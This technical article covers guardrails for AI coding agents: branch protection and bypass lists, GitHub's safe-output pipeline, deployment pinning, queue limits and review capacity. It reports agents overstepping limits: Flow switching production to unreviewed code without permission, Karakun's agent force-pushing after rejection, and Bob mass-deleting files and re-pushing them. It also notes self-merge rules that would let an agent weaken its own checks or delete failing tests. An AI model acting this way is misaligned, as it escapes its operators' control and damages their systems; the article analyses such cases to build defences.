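By default, a branch protection rule doesn't apply to the repository's administrators, and a developer who owns a personal project is its administrator. An agent that uses the developer's account inherits the exemption, so it can push to `main` despite the rule. If the developer switches the exemption off, the rule blocks both of them. Rulesets have no automatic exemption, and KodeKloud, a training site, shows one with an empty bypass list that applies to administrators too. But developers who add themselves to the bypass list also exempt their agents.

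Required reviews have the same problem. A developer working alone might require someone other than the last pusher to approve each change. If the agent pushes under the developer's name, GitHub counts the developer as the last pusher, so the developer can't approve the agent's work.

Karakun's developer recommends a separate machine account or an installed GitHub App, without bypass rights. For the invoice repair, that identity needs permission to push branches and open pull requests in one repository. It shouldn't be an administrator or appear on a bypass list. The developer can keep his own exemption, and the agent's mistakes no longer appear under his name. An app also has the advantage of tokens that GitHub issues on demand and revokes automatically.

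A separate account with write access can also approve pull requests, so two agents could approve each other's work. Requiring approval from a code owner, an account designated as responsible for certain files, prevents this as long as the code owners are people.

The new account also achieves little if the agent can still find the old credentials. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent running on a personal laptop can access everything its user can, including login keys. Their program, Terok, runs the agent in a container and keeps the keys outside it. The agent pushes to a separate copy of the repository on the user's machine, and nothing reaches GitHub until the user forwards it. The user can review many small commits at once, though Vyskočil and colleagues admit that the review is a burden and that it's hard to spot a change the agent has hidden. They describe how Terok works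 but don't measure how many bad changes it stops.

### Safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running agents on GitHub's own automation service. Its designers assume that an agent will try to write to things it shouldn't, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), so the agent gets no write permission. Instead, it describes the change it wants in a request, which GitHub calls a safe output. A separate job then decides whether to make the change, a decision that Terok leaves to a person.

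Suppose the agent repairing invoice dates runs in this system:

1. The agent works in a job that can only read from GitHub. It can edit files, create branches and commit in its own copy of the repository.
2. When the repair is ready, the agent calls a tool named `create_pull_request`. A small server checks the format of the request and adds it to a file. The server has no access to GitHub either.
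3. The job saves that file and the agent's commits for the next job to download.
4. A detection job looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs that somebody planted instructions for the agent.
5. Another job, which has write permission, compares the request with the limits that the workflow's author set.
6. If the request passes, this job fetches the latest version of the target branch, applies the agent's commits to a new branch, pushes it and opens the pull request.

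If somebody has changed the target branch in the meantime and the changes conflict, the last job starts the new branch from the older version instead. The pull request then shows the conflict for a person to resolve. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the system to fail closed, which means rejecting a request when a check fails or an error occurs.

Most of the limits have defaults, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists:

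| Limit | Default | Can the workflow's author change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per run | 1 | Yes |
| Files per pull request | 100 | Yes |
| Target branch | One branch, fixed in advance | Yes, by listing others the agent may choose |
| New branch's name | The agent's choice plus random characters | Yes |
| Draft status | Always a draft | Yes, but the agent can't |
| Protected files | Any change blocks the pull request | Yes |
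| Allowed files | No restriction | Yes, by listing permitted paths |

The total size of the changes also has a limit. The pull request page gives it as 1,024 KB, but GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, which was updated more recently, gives 4,096 KB.

The 100-file limit would have stopped both Karakun deletion commits. It wouldn't have stopped the invalid YAML, but that change would have arrived as a draft pull request.

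The protected files include dependency lists, instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, the `.github` folder and any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. `uv.lock` is on the list, so the invoice repair would fail by default, as it did with the staging allowlist. The workflow's author can have the system open an issue for a person to review instead of failing. The author can also exclude a file from the agent's commits, but excluding `uv.lock` produces the broken build described earlier.

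`.env.local` isn't protected by default because it is a file, and the rule for names that start with a dot covers only folders. Catching it by name requires the `allowed-files` setting, which works as a staging allowlist at the host. The check for protected files still applies when this setting is on. The allowlist lets through deletions inside a permitted folder, a gap that a separate list for deletions would close.

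An agent can also ask to add commits to an existing pull request. If somebody else has pushed to that branch first, the system opens a second pull request into that branch. It doesn't offer the agent a force push, which Karakun's agent used after a rejection. One setting lets the system replace an existing branch, but the author has to enable it.

Pull requests created this way don't start CI by default. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains that GitHub ignores events caused by its default token so that one job can't trigger an endless chain of others. This also keeps an agent from filling the build servers, but the repair goes untested. If `main` has required checks, the pull request can't merge until they run. The author can supply a second token, which the system uses to push an empty commit that starts CI. Replacing the default token for the whole operation also works, but it gives the job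 more permissions than it needs.

These limits restrict how large a change can be and where it can be made. An agent can still propose a wrong date format in the right file, a risk acknowledged in the specification. A human reviewer would normally catch the error, but GitHub now has an experimental output that automatically merges pull requests once they meet configured conditions, so a workflow's author can remove human review.

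### Branch limits in other hosted agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows can run Copilot, Claude or Codex, with the same branch limits for all three. Only the protected instruction files differ. With Claude, for instance, the system also protects `CLAUDE.md` and the `.claude` folder.

The vendors also host these agents themselves, with different limits. In late 2025, Copilot's coding agent could push to a new branch with a name starting with `copilot/`, or to the branch of a pull request where someone had asked for its help. Claude Code on the web sent its pushes through a proxy that accepted only the session's working branch. Codex showed its changes to the user and let them open a pull request. Under those defaults, none of the three could push to `main` on its own initiative. The vendors revise these services often, so operators should check the current settings before relying on them.

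### Approval before deployment

GitHub controls what runs in production through environments, not through protection of `main`. An environment is a named deployment target, such as `production`, with its own secrets and rules. The owner can require a person's approval, limit which branches may deploy, or set a waiting period. A job that names the environment can't start until it meets these rules. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* recommends such approval for production and other sensitive operations.

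The rules only cover jobs that name the environment. In the Karakun incident, Vercel monitored the repository and deployed automatically after each push to `main`, so an approval rule at GitHub wouldn't have delayed the deployment. The owner would have had to turn off automatic deployment at Vercel.

An agent that can log in to the production server can change it without pushing. In *The Agent That Went Rogue*, Specter describes an agent called Flow that was supposed to write code and submit it for review. On 7 March 2026, Flow allegedly switched the production server from its approved branch to one with unreviewed accessibility changes, then built the product there. It also ran `git add -A`, and the resulting commit included a backup folder with 3,571 files. It was the fourth time the agent had changed production without permission.

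Nobody has verified this account. The post advertises the operator's own product, and it gives 18:06 as the time of the branch switch, while the log it quotes shows 18:22. But the failure it describes is plausible, because no technical control kept the server on the approved branch. The operator responded by blocking Flow from running any shell commands. The operator also added a written rule that production changes need a direct message from a person, so that one agent can't pass on an approval to another.

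Denying all commands is effective but costly, since Flow can no longer run its own tests. A narrower remedy is to pin the server to what somebody approved:

1. When a person approves a release, the deployment system records the ID of the approved commit. A branch name is too loose, because the next push moves the branch.
2. A deployment account that the agent can't use checks out that commit on the server.
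3. Before every build or restart, a script compares `git rev-parse HEAD` with the recorded ID and confirms that `git status --porcelain` prints nothing. If either check fails, the script refuses to continue.

The agent must not be able to edit the script or the record. Ideally it has no login on the server, and it can then run anything on a test machine.

### When an agent may merge its own work

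Host rules that require review create their own queue. Bob, an autonomous agent that runs 8 to 12 sessions a day, produced pull requests faster than its creator, Erik, could read them. *Earning Merge Authority* (Bob, 2026) reports that before Bob gained the right to merge some of its own pull requests, half of its sessions ended with all tasks blocked, and that the share had reached 85% in February.

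A script decides which pull requests qualify, and all of these conditions must hold:

- The pull request is in Bob's own repository, Bob wrote it, and it isn't a draft.
- Every changed file belongs to one category: documentation, tests, or CI and related configuration.
- No file is on a list of sensitive paths, which includes `CLAUDE.md`, `.env` and the folder for secrets.
- All CI checks pass, and an automatic reviewer called Greptile has finished its review.

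A monitoring service runs the script every ten minutes and merges what qualifies, without calling a language model. It logs each merge so Erik can look at it later. A person must still review product code in shared repositories.

Bob reports that the share of blocked sessions fell to 20% and that no merge went wrong. These results are very little evidence of safety, because Bob published the post on the day the system went live and the 20% comes from ten sessions, about a day's work. The share had also been 15–20% in January, before Bob could merge anything.

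The CI category looks like a mistake because it includes the `.github` folder, which GitHub's own system protects by default. An agent that can merge changes there can weaken the checks that decide whether its next pull request qualifies. The test category has a similar problem, because deleting a failing test counts as a test-only change. Documentation is safer, though GitHub protects files such as `README.md` because agents often read them as instructions or background, so an error there can affect later work.

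If Bob's sessions use the same credentials as the monitoring service, Bob could merge a pull request without running the script. Giving merge rights only to the service's account would make the conditions binding. A cautious version would allow merging documentation that agents don't read and new tests that don't change existing ones.

### Changes the host can't stop

A host can't refuse anything that happens before a push, such as a `git reset --hard` that discards a day's uncommitted edits.

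A rule on `main` doesn't stop an agent from pushing a secret to an unprotected branch such as `fix-dates`, and in a public repository anybody can read that branch immediately. Push protection covers such branches too, but it blocks only the secrets it recognizes. A more thorough scan in CI runs after the push, when the secret is already on the host. Somebody still has to revoke the secret, even if the scan keeps it out of `main`.

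Deployments can start from any branch too. Many hosting services build a preview of every pushed branch, and a preview connected to the live customer database can do serious damage. An agent with cloud credentials can also deploy directly from its own machine. Keeping those credentials in a protected environment prevents this, provided the agent can't reach another copy.

Colleagues' draft branches are usually unprotected, so an agent with write access can force-push over them or delete them. A repository owner can write a rule that matches every branch and lets the agent's account push only to names such as `agent/*`. Few teams will want to restrict their own members this way, but if the agent has its own account, they can exempt everyone else.

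## Queue backpressure as a limit on how much work an agent submits

Every push that passes the host's rules can start a build, and every pull request needs a reviewer. An agent that stays on its own branch and commits only permitted files can still hold up a whole team by submitting more work than the build servers or reviewers can finish. A limit on volume can prevent this, but checks on files and branches can't because they apply to one change at a time.

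### How agents flood a queue

An agent in a loop without a stopping rule can submit many useless builds. Suppose the tests on the build server fail because a password there has expired, and the agent has instructions to push until the tests pass. It will edit the code, push, wait ten minutes for the next failure and try again. Editing the code can't renew the password, so the agent will submit 60 builds in ten hours overnight. A stopping rule might allow five builds per task, or halt the agent when the same error appears twice in a row.

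Retries multiply when several layers of software each make them. Say the agent runs a submission command up to three times, the command sends its request up to three times, and a gateway in front of the queue forwards each request up to three times. If the queue is down, one job leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. The same settings do little harm while the queue is healthy. If every call fails independently with the same probability, the average number of calls per job is:

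| Share of calls that fail | Average calls per job |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

Retries therefore add the most traffic when the queue is already overloaded, which makes more calls fail. This happened at GitHub on 17 August 2026, when overloaded load balancers caused login failures across many services and a retry bug in client software then sharply increased traffic to one of them (GitHub's August availability report, 2026). Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470*, a copy of GitHub's incident notice, reports that traffic to this service rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Techzine reported that GitHub planned to fix the retry behavior of the code editor VS Code, so the bug was in ordinary software and no agent had decided to retry. But an agent harness that automatically repeats failed calls can have the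 same bug.

Jobs can also create jobs. If each failed build starts an agent that pushes a fix, and each push starts another build, then each build leads on average to m further builds, where m is the fraction of builds that fail. The first build leads to m builds, those lead to m² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the first build, is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. The expected total is 2.5 builds if 60% of builds fail, and 10 if 90% fail.

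When m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. If the harness started two agents for each failed build instead of one, m would be 1.2. Some chains would still die out by chance, but after thirty rounds, a round would contain about 237 builds on average. GitHub stops such chains after the first job because events caused by its default token don't start CI.

Many agents can react to the same event. If somebody breaks `main` while fifty agents are working on branches, all fifty may see failing tests, investigate and push a fix. AutoGPT had a review system that started eight agents for each pull request, which was so expensive that the maintainers now run it only on very small or very large pull requests, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. They also switched off an agent that commented on every failed build, because builds failed often and the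 comments added noise. When `main` breaks, it would help to let one agent claim the problem and have the others wait for its fix.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose an agent submits 40 short test jobs a minute and the workers finish 12. The backlog grows by 28 jobs a minute, so after an hour 1,680 jobs are waiting, and a new job waits 1,680 / 12 = 140 minutes. A maximum queue length of 60 would shorten that wait considerably, as would a token bucket, a rate limit that here allows a steady 10 jobs a minute plus a burst of 20.

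| Limit | Jobs admitted in the first hour | Waiting after an hour | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 1,680 | 140 minutes |
| Queue of at most 60 | 780 | 60 | 5 minutes |
| Token bucket | 620 | almost none | under 2 minutes |

The workers can finish 720 jobs an hour, so the token bucket keeps the load below their capacity. The short queue admits slightly more, but it stays full. In both cases the agent tries to run 2,400 jobs, and well over half are never admitted.

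Little's law says that in a system that is stable over the long run, the average number of jobs equals the average arrival rate times the average time a job spends there, or L = λW. The law holds however irregularly the jobs arrive. In the short queue, 60 jobs are waiting and 12 a minute are admitted, so the average wait is 60 / 12 = 5 minutes. An operator can also use the law to set a queue's limit from the longest acceptable wait. If nobody should wait more than 10 minutes, the queue can hold 12 × 10 = 120 jobs. The law doesn't apply to the queue without a limit, because that queue never becomes stable.

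The token bucket's steady rate is 10 rather than 12 because a queue can grow long while its workers still have idle time. For one worker, with jobs of random length arriving at random times, the average number of jobs in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the worker is busy. That is 4 jobs at 80% and 99 jobs at 99%. Real build systems have several workers and jobs that are less random, so their numbers differ, but their queues also lengthen steeply as the workers approach full use.

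### What happens when the queue is full

A queue with a maximum length can make the sender wait for a free place, reject the new job, or drop a job that is already waiting.

Making the sender wait is the most direct form of backpressure, since a waiting agent can't submit anything else. But each waiting request occupies a connection and some memory, and the agent's harness may give up, treat the wait as a failure and try again. GitHub's *Incident with Actions* (2026) describes a related problem in GitHub's CI service. An internal service ran out of memory, requests to it waited until they timed out, and about 2% of workflows started late. Waiting can also stop all the workers. If jobs submit more jobs to the same queue, every worker may end up running a job that is waiting for space in the queue, which only the workers can free.

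Rejection avoids both problems because the sender gets an answer at once. However, an agent can react by resubmitting immediately, which keeps the queue busy refusing jobs. Dropping suits jobs whose results no longer matter, but the queue has to report each dropped job. Otherwise the agent waits for a result that never comes and eventually resubmits the job.

A maximum queue length also doesn't guarantee a maximum wait, because the completion rate can fall. If half the workers fail, a queue of 60 takes 10 minutes to clear instead of 5. Limiting the expected wait, calculated as the queue's length divided by the current completion rate, avoids this problem.

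The main weakness of a shared maximum is that one agent can use all of it. In the example, the queue fills up in just over two minutes. After that, the agent keeps submitting 40 jobs a minute but only 12 places open up, so the queue rejects about 70% of all submissions. A colleague's urgent repair would wait only five minutes once accepted, but it would probably be rejected on the first attempt.

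### Limits for each agent

Limiting each agent's submissions leaves room in the queue for everyone else. The token bucket in the example holds up to 20 tokens and gains 10 a minute. Each job uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. An agent can therefore submit at most 620 jobs in any hour, using 20 saved tokens and 600 new ones. The saved tokens let it submit several tests together after a quiet period, which a strict limit of one job every six seconds would prevent.

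However, a token bucket does not adjust to the state of the workers. If half of them fail and the rest finish 6 jobs a minute, the bucket still admits 10 a minute, and 240 jobs are waiting after an hour. The limit also applies per bucket, so an agent that starts four subagents, each with its own bucket, can submit 3,100 jobs an hour. A ten-second style check also uses as many tokens as a forty-minute build, unless the operator sets the number of tokens by a job's expected length.

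A cap on unfinished jobs slows the agent down as the queue gets longer, without anyone changing a setting. In the invoice example, the eight build servers need ten minutes per build. With a cap of four unfinished builds, the agent can submit a fifth only when one of them finishes. By Little's law, it gets at most 24 builds an hour when there is no queue. If colleagues fill the queue and a build takes 30 minutes from submission to result, the same cap allows at most 8 an hour.

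The cap fails if jobs end too quickly. When a broken script makes every build crash after two seconds, an agent with four places can submit 7,200 builds an hour, so the agent also needs a token bucket. If jobs never end, four stuck builds lock the agent out, so each job needs a time limit, preferably a short one. GitHub (2026) reported that during a June 2026 incident, some of its automatic code reviews ran until they timed out instead of failing quickly. The company then added shorter limits.

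Both kinds of limit depend on which jobs are counted together. Jobs from subagents should count toward their parent task, and an agent should have its own account so that it doesn't use up its user's allowance. AutoGPT's tools, for example, logged in to GitHub's API as individual users and quickly reached the request limit, so the maintainers recommend giving the tools their own app identity.

A limit applied too broadly can itself cause an outage. On 9 April 2026, a bug applied a limit meant for one installation of GitHub's Copilot coding agent to all its users. The wait for a new session reached 54 minutes instead of the usual 15–40 seconds, and about 22,700 jobs started late or failed, according to GitHub (2026). The outage came in waves because another bug kept the limit in force after it should have expired, according to a second GitHub incident notice (2026). In August, GitHub switched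 on a protective limit more broadly than it intended, and no new Copilot agent job started on time for 52 minutes. GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026) says that no jobs were lost. Before enforcing a new limit, a team should therefore spend a few days logging what the limit would refuse.

### Duplicate and outdated jobs

Some jobs in a flooded queue are repeats. If an agent submits a build and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives, the agent can't tell whether the queue has the job. If it submits the build again, the build may run twice.

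An idempotency key makes the second submission safe. The key is a label that the harness attaches to the job, such as the repository, the commit and the name of the test suite. The queue stores the key with the job, and when the same key arrives again, it returns the existing job's ID and status without starting another run. The harness should create the key, because if the model writes a new one for each attempt, the queue will start duplicate runs.

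Several details can go wrong:

- If two copies arrive at the same moment, both may pass the check before the queue has stored either. The queue has to check and store the key in one indivisible step.
- Amending a commit changes its ID even if the files stay the same, so the repeat looks like a new job. A key based on the ID of the commit's contents, which `git rev-parse HEAD^{tree}` prints, doesn't have this problem.
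- Sometimes a second run is legitimate, for example when a test fails at random. The key then needs an attempt number, and the harness should limit how high it can go.
- Queues usually delete old keys after a while. A retry that comes later will run again.

Other jobs are different from each other but no longer useful. If an agent pushes three times in ten minutes, only the last version can still merge, so the builds of the first two are mostly wasted. In GitHub Actions, a workflow's author can cancel them with three lines:

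```
concurrency:
  group: ci-${{ github.ref }}
  cancel-in-progress: true
```

The second line puts all of a branch's builds in one group, and the third cancels the running build when a newer one arrives. This works well for a developer who pushes twice and then waits, but if an agent pushes every minute, no ten-minute build finishes. It is better to let the running build finish and replace only the waiting one. The agent's 60 pushes an hour then lead to about six builds, all of which produce a result.

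The drawback is that some commits go untested, so it takes longer to find which one broke something. The grouping also doesn't limit an agent that opens a new branch for every attempt. This method is unsuitable for deployments, because stopping one halfway can leave a server with parts of two versions.

A cancelled job also has to be removed from every part of the system. During GitHub's outage of 6 August, the machines that run CI jobs received jobs that had already been revoked, and got stuck retrying them while valid jobs waited. In its report, GitHub called the result a "self-amplifying backlog". The company had to deploy a fix before it could drain the queue, and the outage lasted almost eleven hours.

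### Retries and circuit breakers

The easiest way to stop retries from multiplying is to allow them in only one layer. If the harness makes three attempts and every other layer makes one, the result is three calls instead of 27. The harness is usually the best place for retries because it has a record of which task the job belongs to and whether the user still needs it.

The harness should also use exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, for example one minute, then two, then four. Backoff alone can still produce bursts. If the queue rejects jobs from 60 agents at noon and all of them wait exactly one minute, 60 jobs arrive together at 12:01. Adding a random delay of up to five minutes spreads them out to about 12 a minute, which is what the workers in the example can finish.

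Backoff delays only jobs that have failed. While an agent waits to resubmit one build, it can start another task and submit a new build, so the total number of jobs it submits may hardly fall. The cap on unfinished jobs helps here, as long as it counts jobs waiting to be retried.

A retry budget limits the total directly. Suppose each layer may send at most one retry for every ten first attempts. Even if every call fails, each layer then increases traffic by at most 10%, and three layers together by about 33%. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* announced retry limits and retry budgets for calls between the company's services, after retries had worsened the outages of 6 and 17 August.

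A circuit breaker temporarily stops all submissions. For instance, after five failed submissions in a row, the harness might wait ten minutes and then send a single trial job. If the queue accepts it, normal work resumes; if not, the harness waits another ten minutes. The breaker must count only queue failures, because counting failed tests would interrupt an agent during normal debugging, when some tests are expected to fail. When many harnesses share one queue, they should send their trial jobs at random times so that the recovering queue doesn't receive them all at once.

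GitHub had no automatic breaker for its CI service when a burst of events overloaded a database on 26 August. Engineers limited the incoming work by hand, but their first limit was slightly too high to protect the database. Restoring the service took almost three hours, partly because they had to raise the limit in small steps to avoid another overload. GitHub has said it will add an automatic breaker.

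### Room for people, and an emergency stop

Even a well-behaved group of agents can fill a queue. To keep the wait short for people, an operator can reserve part of the capacity for them. If the workers finish 12 jobs a minute and 3 of those are reserved for people, the agents can use 9. The token bucket's rate of 10 in the example would then be too high and would have to fall to perhaps 8.

Reserved workers are idle when nobody needs them. The operator can lend them to agents as long as people's jobs go to the front of the queue, and a person then waits at most until one running job finishes. That wait is fine for two-minute tests but not for two-hour ones. If people always go first and submit enough work, the agents' jobs may never run, so agents need a small guaranteed share. The arrangement also depends on correctly identifying who submitted each job, because an agent that uses a developer's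 account gets the developer's priority.

When the limits fail, somebody has to be able to stop everything. Closing the agent's window isn't enough, because in the example that would leave 1,680 jobs in the queue and keep the workers busy for 140 minutes. The order of the steps matters:

1. Reject all new jobs from the agent's account at the queue.
2. Stop the harness, its subagents and any schedules or events that would start them again.
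3. Cancel the agent's waiting jobs.
4. Go through the running jobs. Tests can stop at once, but a deployment or a database migration may have to finish first.

If somebody cancels the waiting jobs before stopping the agent, the agent may mistake their disappearance for a failure and submit them again. The stop has to work while the queue is overloaded, so it shouldn't be a job in that queue or a page on the same server, and it needs to be rehearsed. After the outage of 26 August, GitHub listed faster cancelling of stuck runs as a planned repair because some jobs had stayed in the queue after everything else had recovered.

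### What a refusal should contain

An agent reads the error message and decides what to do next, whereas ordinary software follows the retry rule its programmer wrote. An unclear message can therefore add to the overload. For example, "Error 403: forbidden" looks like a permission problem, so an agent may try another account. "Request failed" may prompt it to retry immediately.

The web already has a standard code for this situation, 429 ("too many requests"), and a field called `Retry-After` for the waiting time. Both are useful to the harness, but the agent needs to know more than that:

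| Cause | What the agent should do | What the refusal has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Queue full | Wait | The earliest time for another attempt |
| Too many unfinished jobs | Wait for one to finish | The IDs of those jobs |
| Job already in the queue | Wait for its result | The existing job's ID and status |
| Task's allowance used up | Stop and report | That retrying won't help, and who can raise the limit |
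| Emergency stop | Stop all work on the task | That only a person can lift the stop |

Every refusal should also make clear that the queue didn't accept the job, and which other submissions the limit covers. Without the second point, an agent might reasonably try again from a different branch or hand the job to a subagent. A complete message could read:

```
Not accepted. This task has reached its limit of 4 unfinished builds:
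4102, 4105, 4107, 4110. The limit covers all branches and subagents.
Do not resubmit. This session will resume when a build finishes.
```

There is some evidence that agents respond to explicit rules of this kind. AutoGPT's maintainers warned agents that any pull request that didn't follow the project's template would be closed automatically. They built the tool to do this but never needed to run it, because the agents started following the template. This is one maintainer's account, and filling in a template is easier than abandoning a task. After a clear rejection from Git, however, Karakun's agent immediately tried again with a stronger option.

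The harness should therefore enforce the wait. It can hold the job, end the model's turn and start the model again when a build finishes or the time is up. This also saves money, since a model that checks the queue every few seconds uses tokens each time. If the wait is long, the harness can give the agent work that doesn't need the queue, such as reading code for the next task.

### Throttling, discarding or adding capacity

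Throttling works best when the agent can do the same work with fewer jobs. An agent that has to wait for a build can collect ten edits and test them together, and the team loses almost nothing. Throttling also gives people time to notice that something is wrong. But if every job is necessary, the backlog only moves from the queue to the agent's task list, and the work finishes just as late.

Discarding jobs works well when their results lose their value, as with builds of replaced commits, duplicate jobs or previews that nobody will open. It frees the workers immediately, and it is the only one of these remedies that shortens an existing backlog without more machines. It is the wrong choice for jobs whose effects somebody needs, such as sending an invoice. A queue can discard the least important jobs first, but somebody has to rank them, and agents shouldn't rank their own jobs.

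Adding workers makes sense when the jobs are worth running and the demand will last. In the example, the team would need more than three times as many workers to keep up with 40 jobs a minute, which may well be cheaper than having developers wait. But more workers can't end a loop in which each job creates more than one new job. With the invoice agent, they would only have sped up the overnight builds of fixes that had no chance of working.

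GitHub is the clearest case for adding capacity, because it could not realistically have told its customers to write half as much code. In October 2025, it began a plan to increase capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided it needed thirty times its current scale. GitHub (2026) named agentic development as the main reason. Monthly commits then rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and the August outages, and the company added more than three million processor cores.

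GitHub attributes the outages of 6 and 17 August to not adding capacity before demand exceeded it, and the outage of 26 August to infrastructure that hadn't kept up with growth. During each outage, it reduced or blocked incoming traffic until the systems recovered. Because new machines take months to install and a limit takes effect within seconds, a service that plans to grow still needs limits for when demand exceeds its forecast.

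GitHub's statements are good evidence that agents as a group put a heavy load on code hosts, though the company doesn't publish their share of it. The statements don't describe a single agent flooding a queue by mistake. The retry loops in August were in ordinary software, and the two incidents in the April statement were a merging bug and an overload of the search system, probably caused by a botnet. The case for limiting how many jobs an individual agent submits therefore rests mainly on queueing theory and on outages of conventional software. The theory is solid and applies regardless of who submits the jobs, but it is much less certain how often agents submit too many.

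### Reviewers as a queue

Pull requests wait for reviewers as builds wait for servers, but reviewers can read less carefully when overloaded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

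| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the share that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, so reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful review behaved as if each reviewer had a fixed capacity for it, and most of the extra pull requests bypassed it.

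The delays are consistent with this. Before the increase, nine out of ten pull requests that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped careful review. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have concluded that the problem was solved. Quick approvals can clear an overloaded review queue without anybody noticing the overload, unlike an overloaded build queue, where people complain about the wait.

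It isn't clear that the company's code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, and authors weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. Part of the decline in human review was deliberate, because the company chose to approve some changes automatically toward the end. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, where people used AI tools to write most of the code. An unattended agent working through the night could produce a larger imbalance.

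The autonomous agent Bob had a similar bottleneck, because Erik was its only reviewer. *From 15 PRs to 108* (Bob, 2026) reports 108 pull requests merged in February 2026 and 16 still open at the end of the month. Another passage gives 99 merged, so the numbers are approximate. If 16 open pull requests was typical for the month, Little's law gives an average wait of about four days, but the median merged pull request took only 1.78 hours. Both can be true if Erik merged most of them quickly and left the difficult ones for days.

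Bob concluded that submitting more pull requests only lengthens the queue, so it spread its work over about a dozen repositories. That helps if each repository has its own reviewer, but if one reviewer covers them all, it splits the same queue into parts and makes its length harder to see. Bob's posts also give different figures for how well this worked. In this post, Bob reports that 20% of sessions were blocked, while the later post about merging gives 85% for February, perhaps with a different definition.

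By April, Bob had a hook that checks for duplicate pull requests, which works like an idempotency key for reviews. But *The Three Guardrails You Already Have* (Bob, 2026) also lists a rule never to idle when the most important tasks are blocked and to move on to less important ones. If an agent's main obstacle is a busy reviewer, this rule cancels the backpressure, because a full queue leads the agent to find something else to submit when it should submit less. A better rule would let the agent continue only with work that nobody has to review, such as notes for its own use.

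GitHub now lets repository owners cap the number of open pull requests per user. A user who reaches the cap has to close or merge one before opening another, and pull requests by the user's agents count too, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that the cap can also be set for all of an organization's repositories. AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests in May. Its maintainers and those of the software installer Homebrew praise the feature in comments GitHub chose to publish.

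The cap is for outside contributors and has gaps for a team's own agents. It doesn't apply to accounts with write access, and it doesn't count drafts. GitHub Agentic Workflows opens pull requests as drafts by default, so they would be exempt for both reasons if the workflow's account can write to the repository. An agent can also make room under the cap by closing an older pull request that nobody has read yet. A user can also stay under the cap in each of hundreds of repositories, a gap GitHub says it is working on.

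A team can set a stricter cap in the harness, count drafts as well, and use Little's law to calculate the cap. If the reviewer can properly read four pull requests a day and the average wait should be no more than two days, the agent may have eight open at a time. Bob had set itself almost the same target for March, fewer than eight. The reading speed has to come from reviews in which somebody read the code, because a reviewer who approves forty changes a day without comment would appear to justify a cap of eighty.

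## How the guards fail, what they cost and what can be undone

In late March 2026, the autonomous agent Bob made a commit that deleted 11,632 files, about 1.3 million lines, from its own workspace, a Git repository that holds its tasks, journal, notes and code. The commit passed the workspace's existing guard against large commits. Bob's creator, Erik, restored the branch, but the agent's next session pushed the deletions again. *When an Agent Deletes Itself* (Bob, 2026) explains what went wrong and publishes the code of three new checks, the first of which would have let the original commit through.

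### The incident

Bob had the small task of making a learning system take account of sessions run with Codex. Bob wrote the change, ran the tests and committed, and the `pre-commit` hooks passed.

By then, Git's index listed thousands of files as deleted although they were still on disk. Bob blames prek, a program that runs hooks. While the hooks run, prek sets unstaged changes aside so that the hooks test what the commit will contain, and then restores them. According to Bob, restoring the changes left false deletions in the index, and a broad `git add` then made those deletions real.

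After the push, Erik reset the branch to the last good commit and force-pushed it. But Bob's copy of `master`, the main branch, still contained the bad commits, and its next session started automatically and pushed them again. Git accepted the push because Erik had moved the remote branch back to an ancestor of Bob's copy, so the push only added commits. Erik had to reset the remote branch again, along with Bob's copy. This time he also had to switch off branch protection, which had allowed Bob's push but blocked the reset.

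### Why the old guard let the commit through

Bob gives three reasons the guard failed. It ran only before commits, so nothing checked them again before the push. The hook first looked for prek, and if prek was missing, it reported success and skipped every guard. Bob also calls the guard's filter for submodules (other repositories embedded in the project) too narrow because it didn't cover ordinary files.

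The filter explains the failure only if the guard counted nothing but submodules. If the filter removed submodules from the count, the 11,632 ordinary files would have remained and the guard should have blocked the commit. A missing prek would be a simpler explanation, but Bob also reports that prek caused the false deletions, so it must have run at some point.

A hook that reports success without checking anything is a serious flaw. When a hook crashes, it normally fails closed, because Git blocks the operation if the hook exits with an error. Bob's hook failed open because its script exited successfully when a program it needed was missing. A hook can also fail open without any mistake in its script, because Git ignores hook files that aren't marked as executable.

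Some guards fail open on purpose. destructive_command_guard, which blocks dangerous commands from agents, lets through any command it can't parse or check in time, to avoid breaking workflows. oops-guard, which warns people about dangerous commands in their own command line, also fails open so that a fault can't lock them out. That makes sense for a person, who needs a working command line to repair the guard, but an unattended agent can wait for someone else to repair it.

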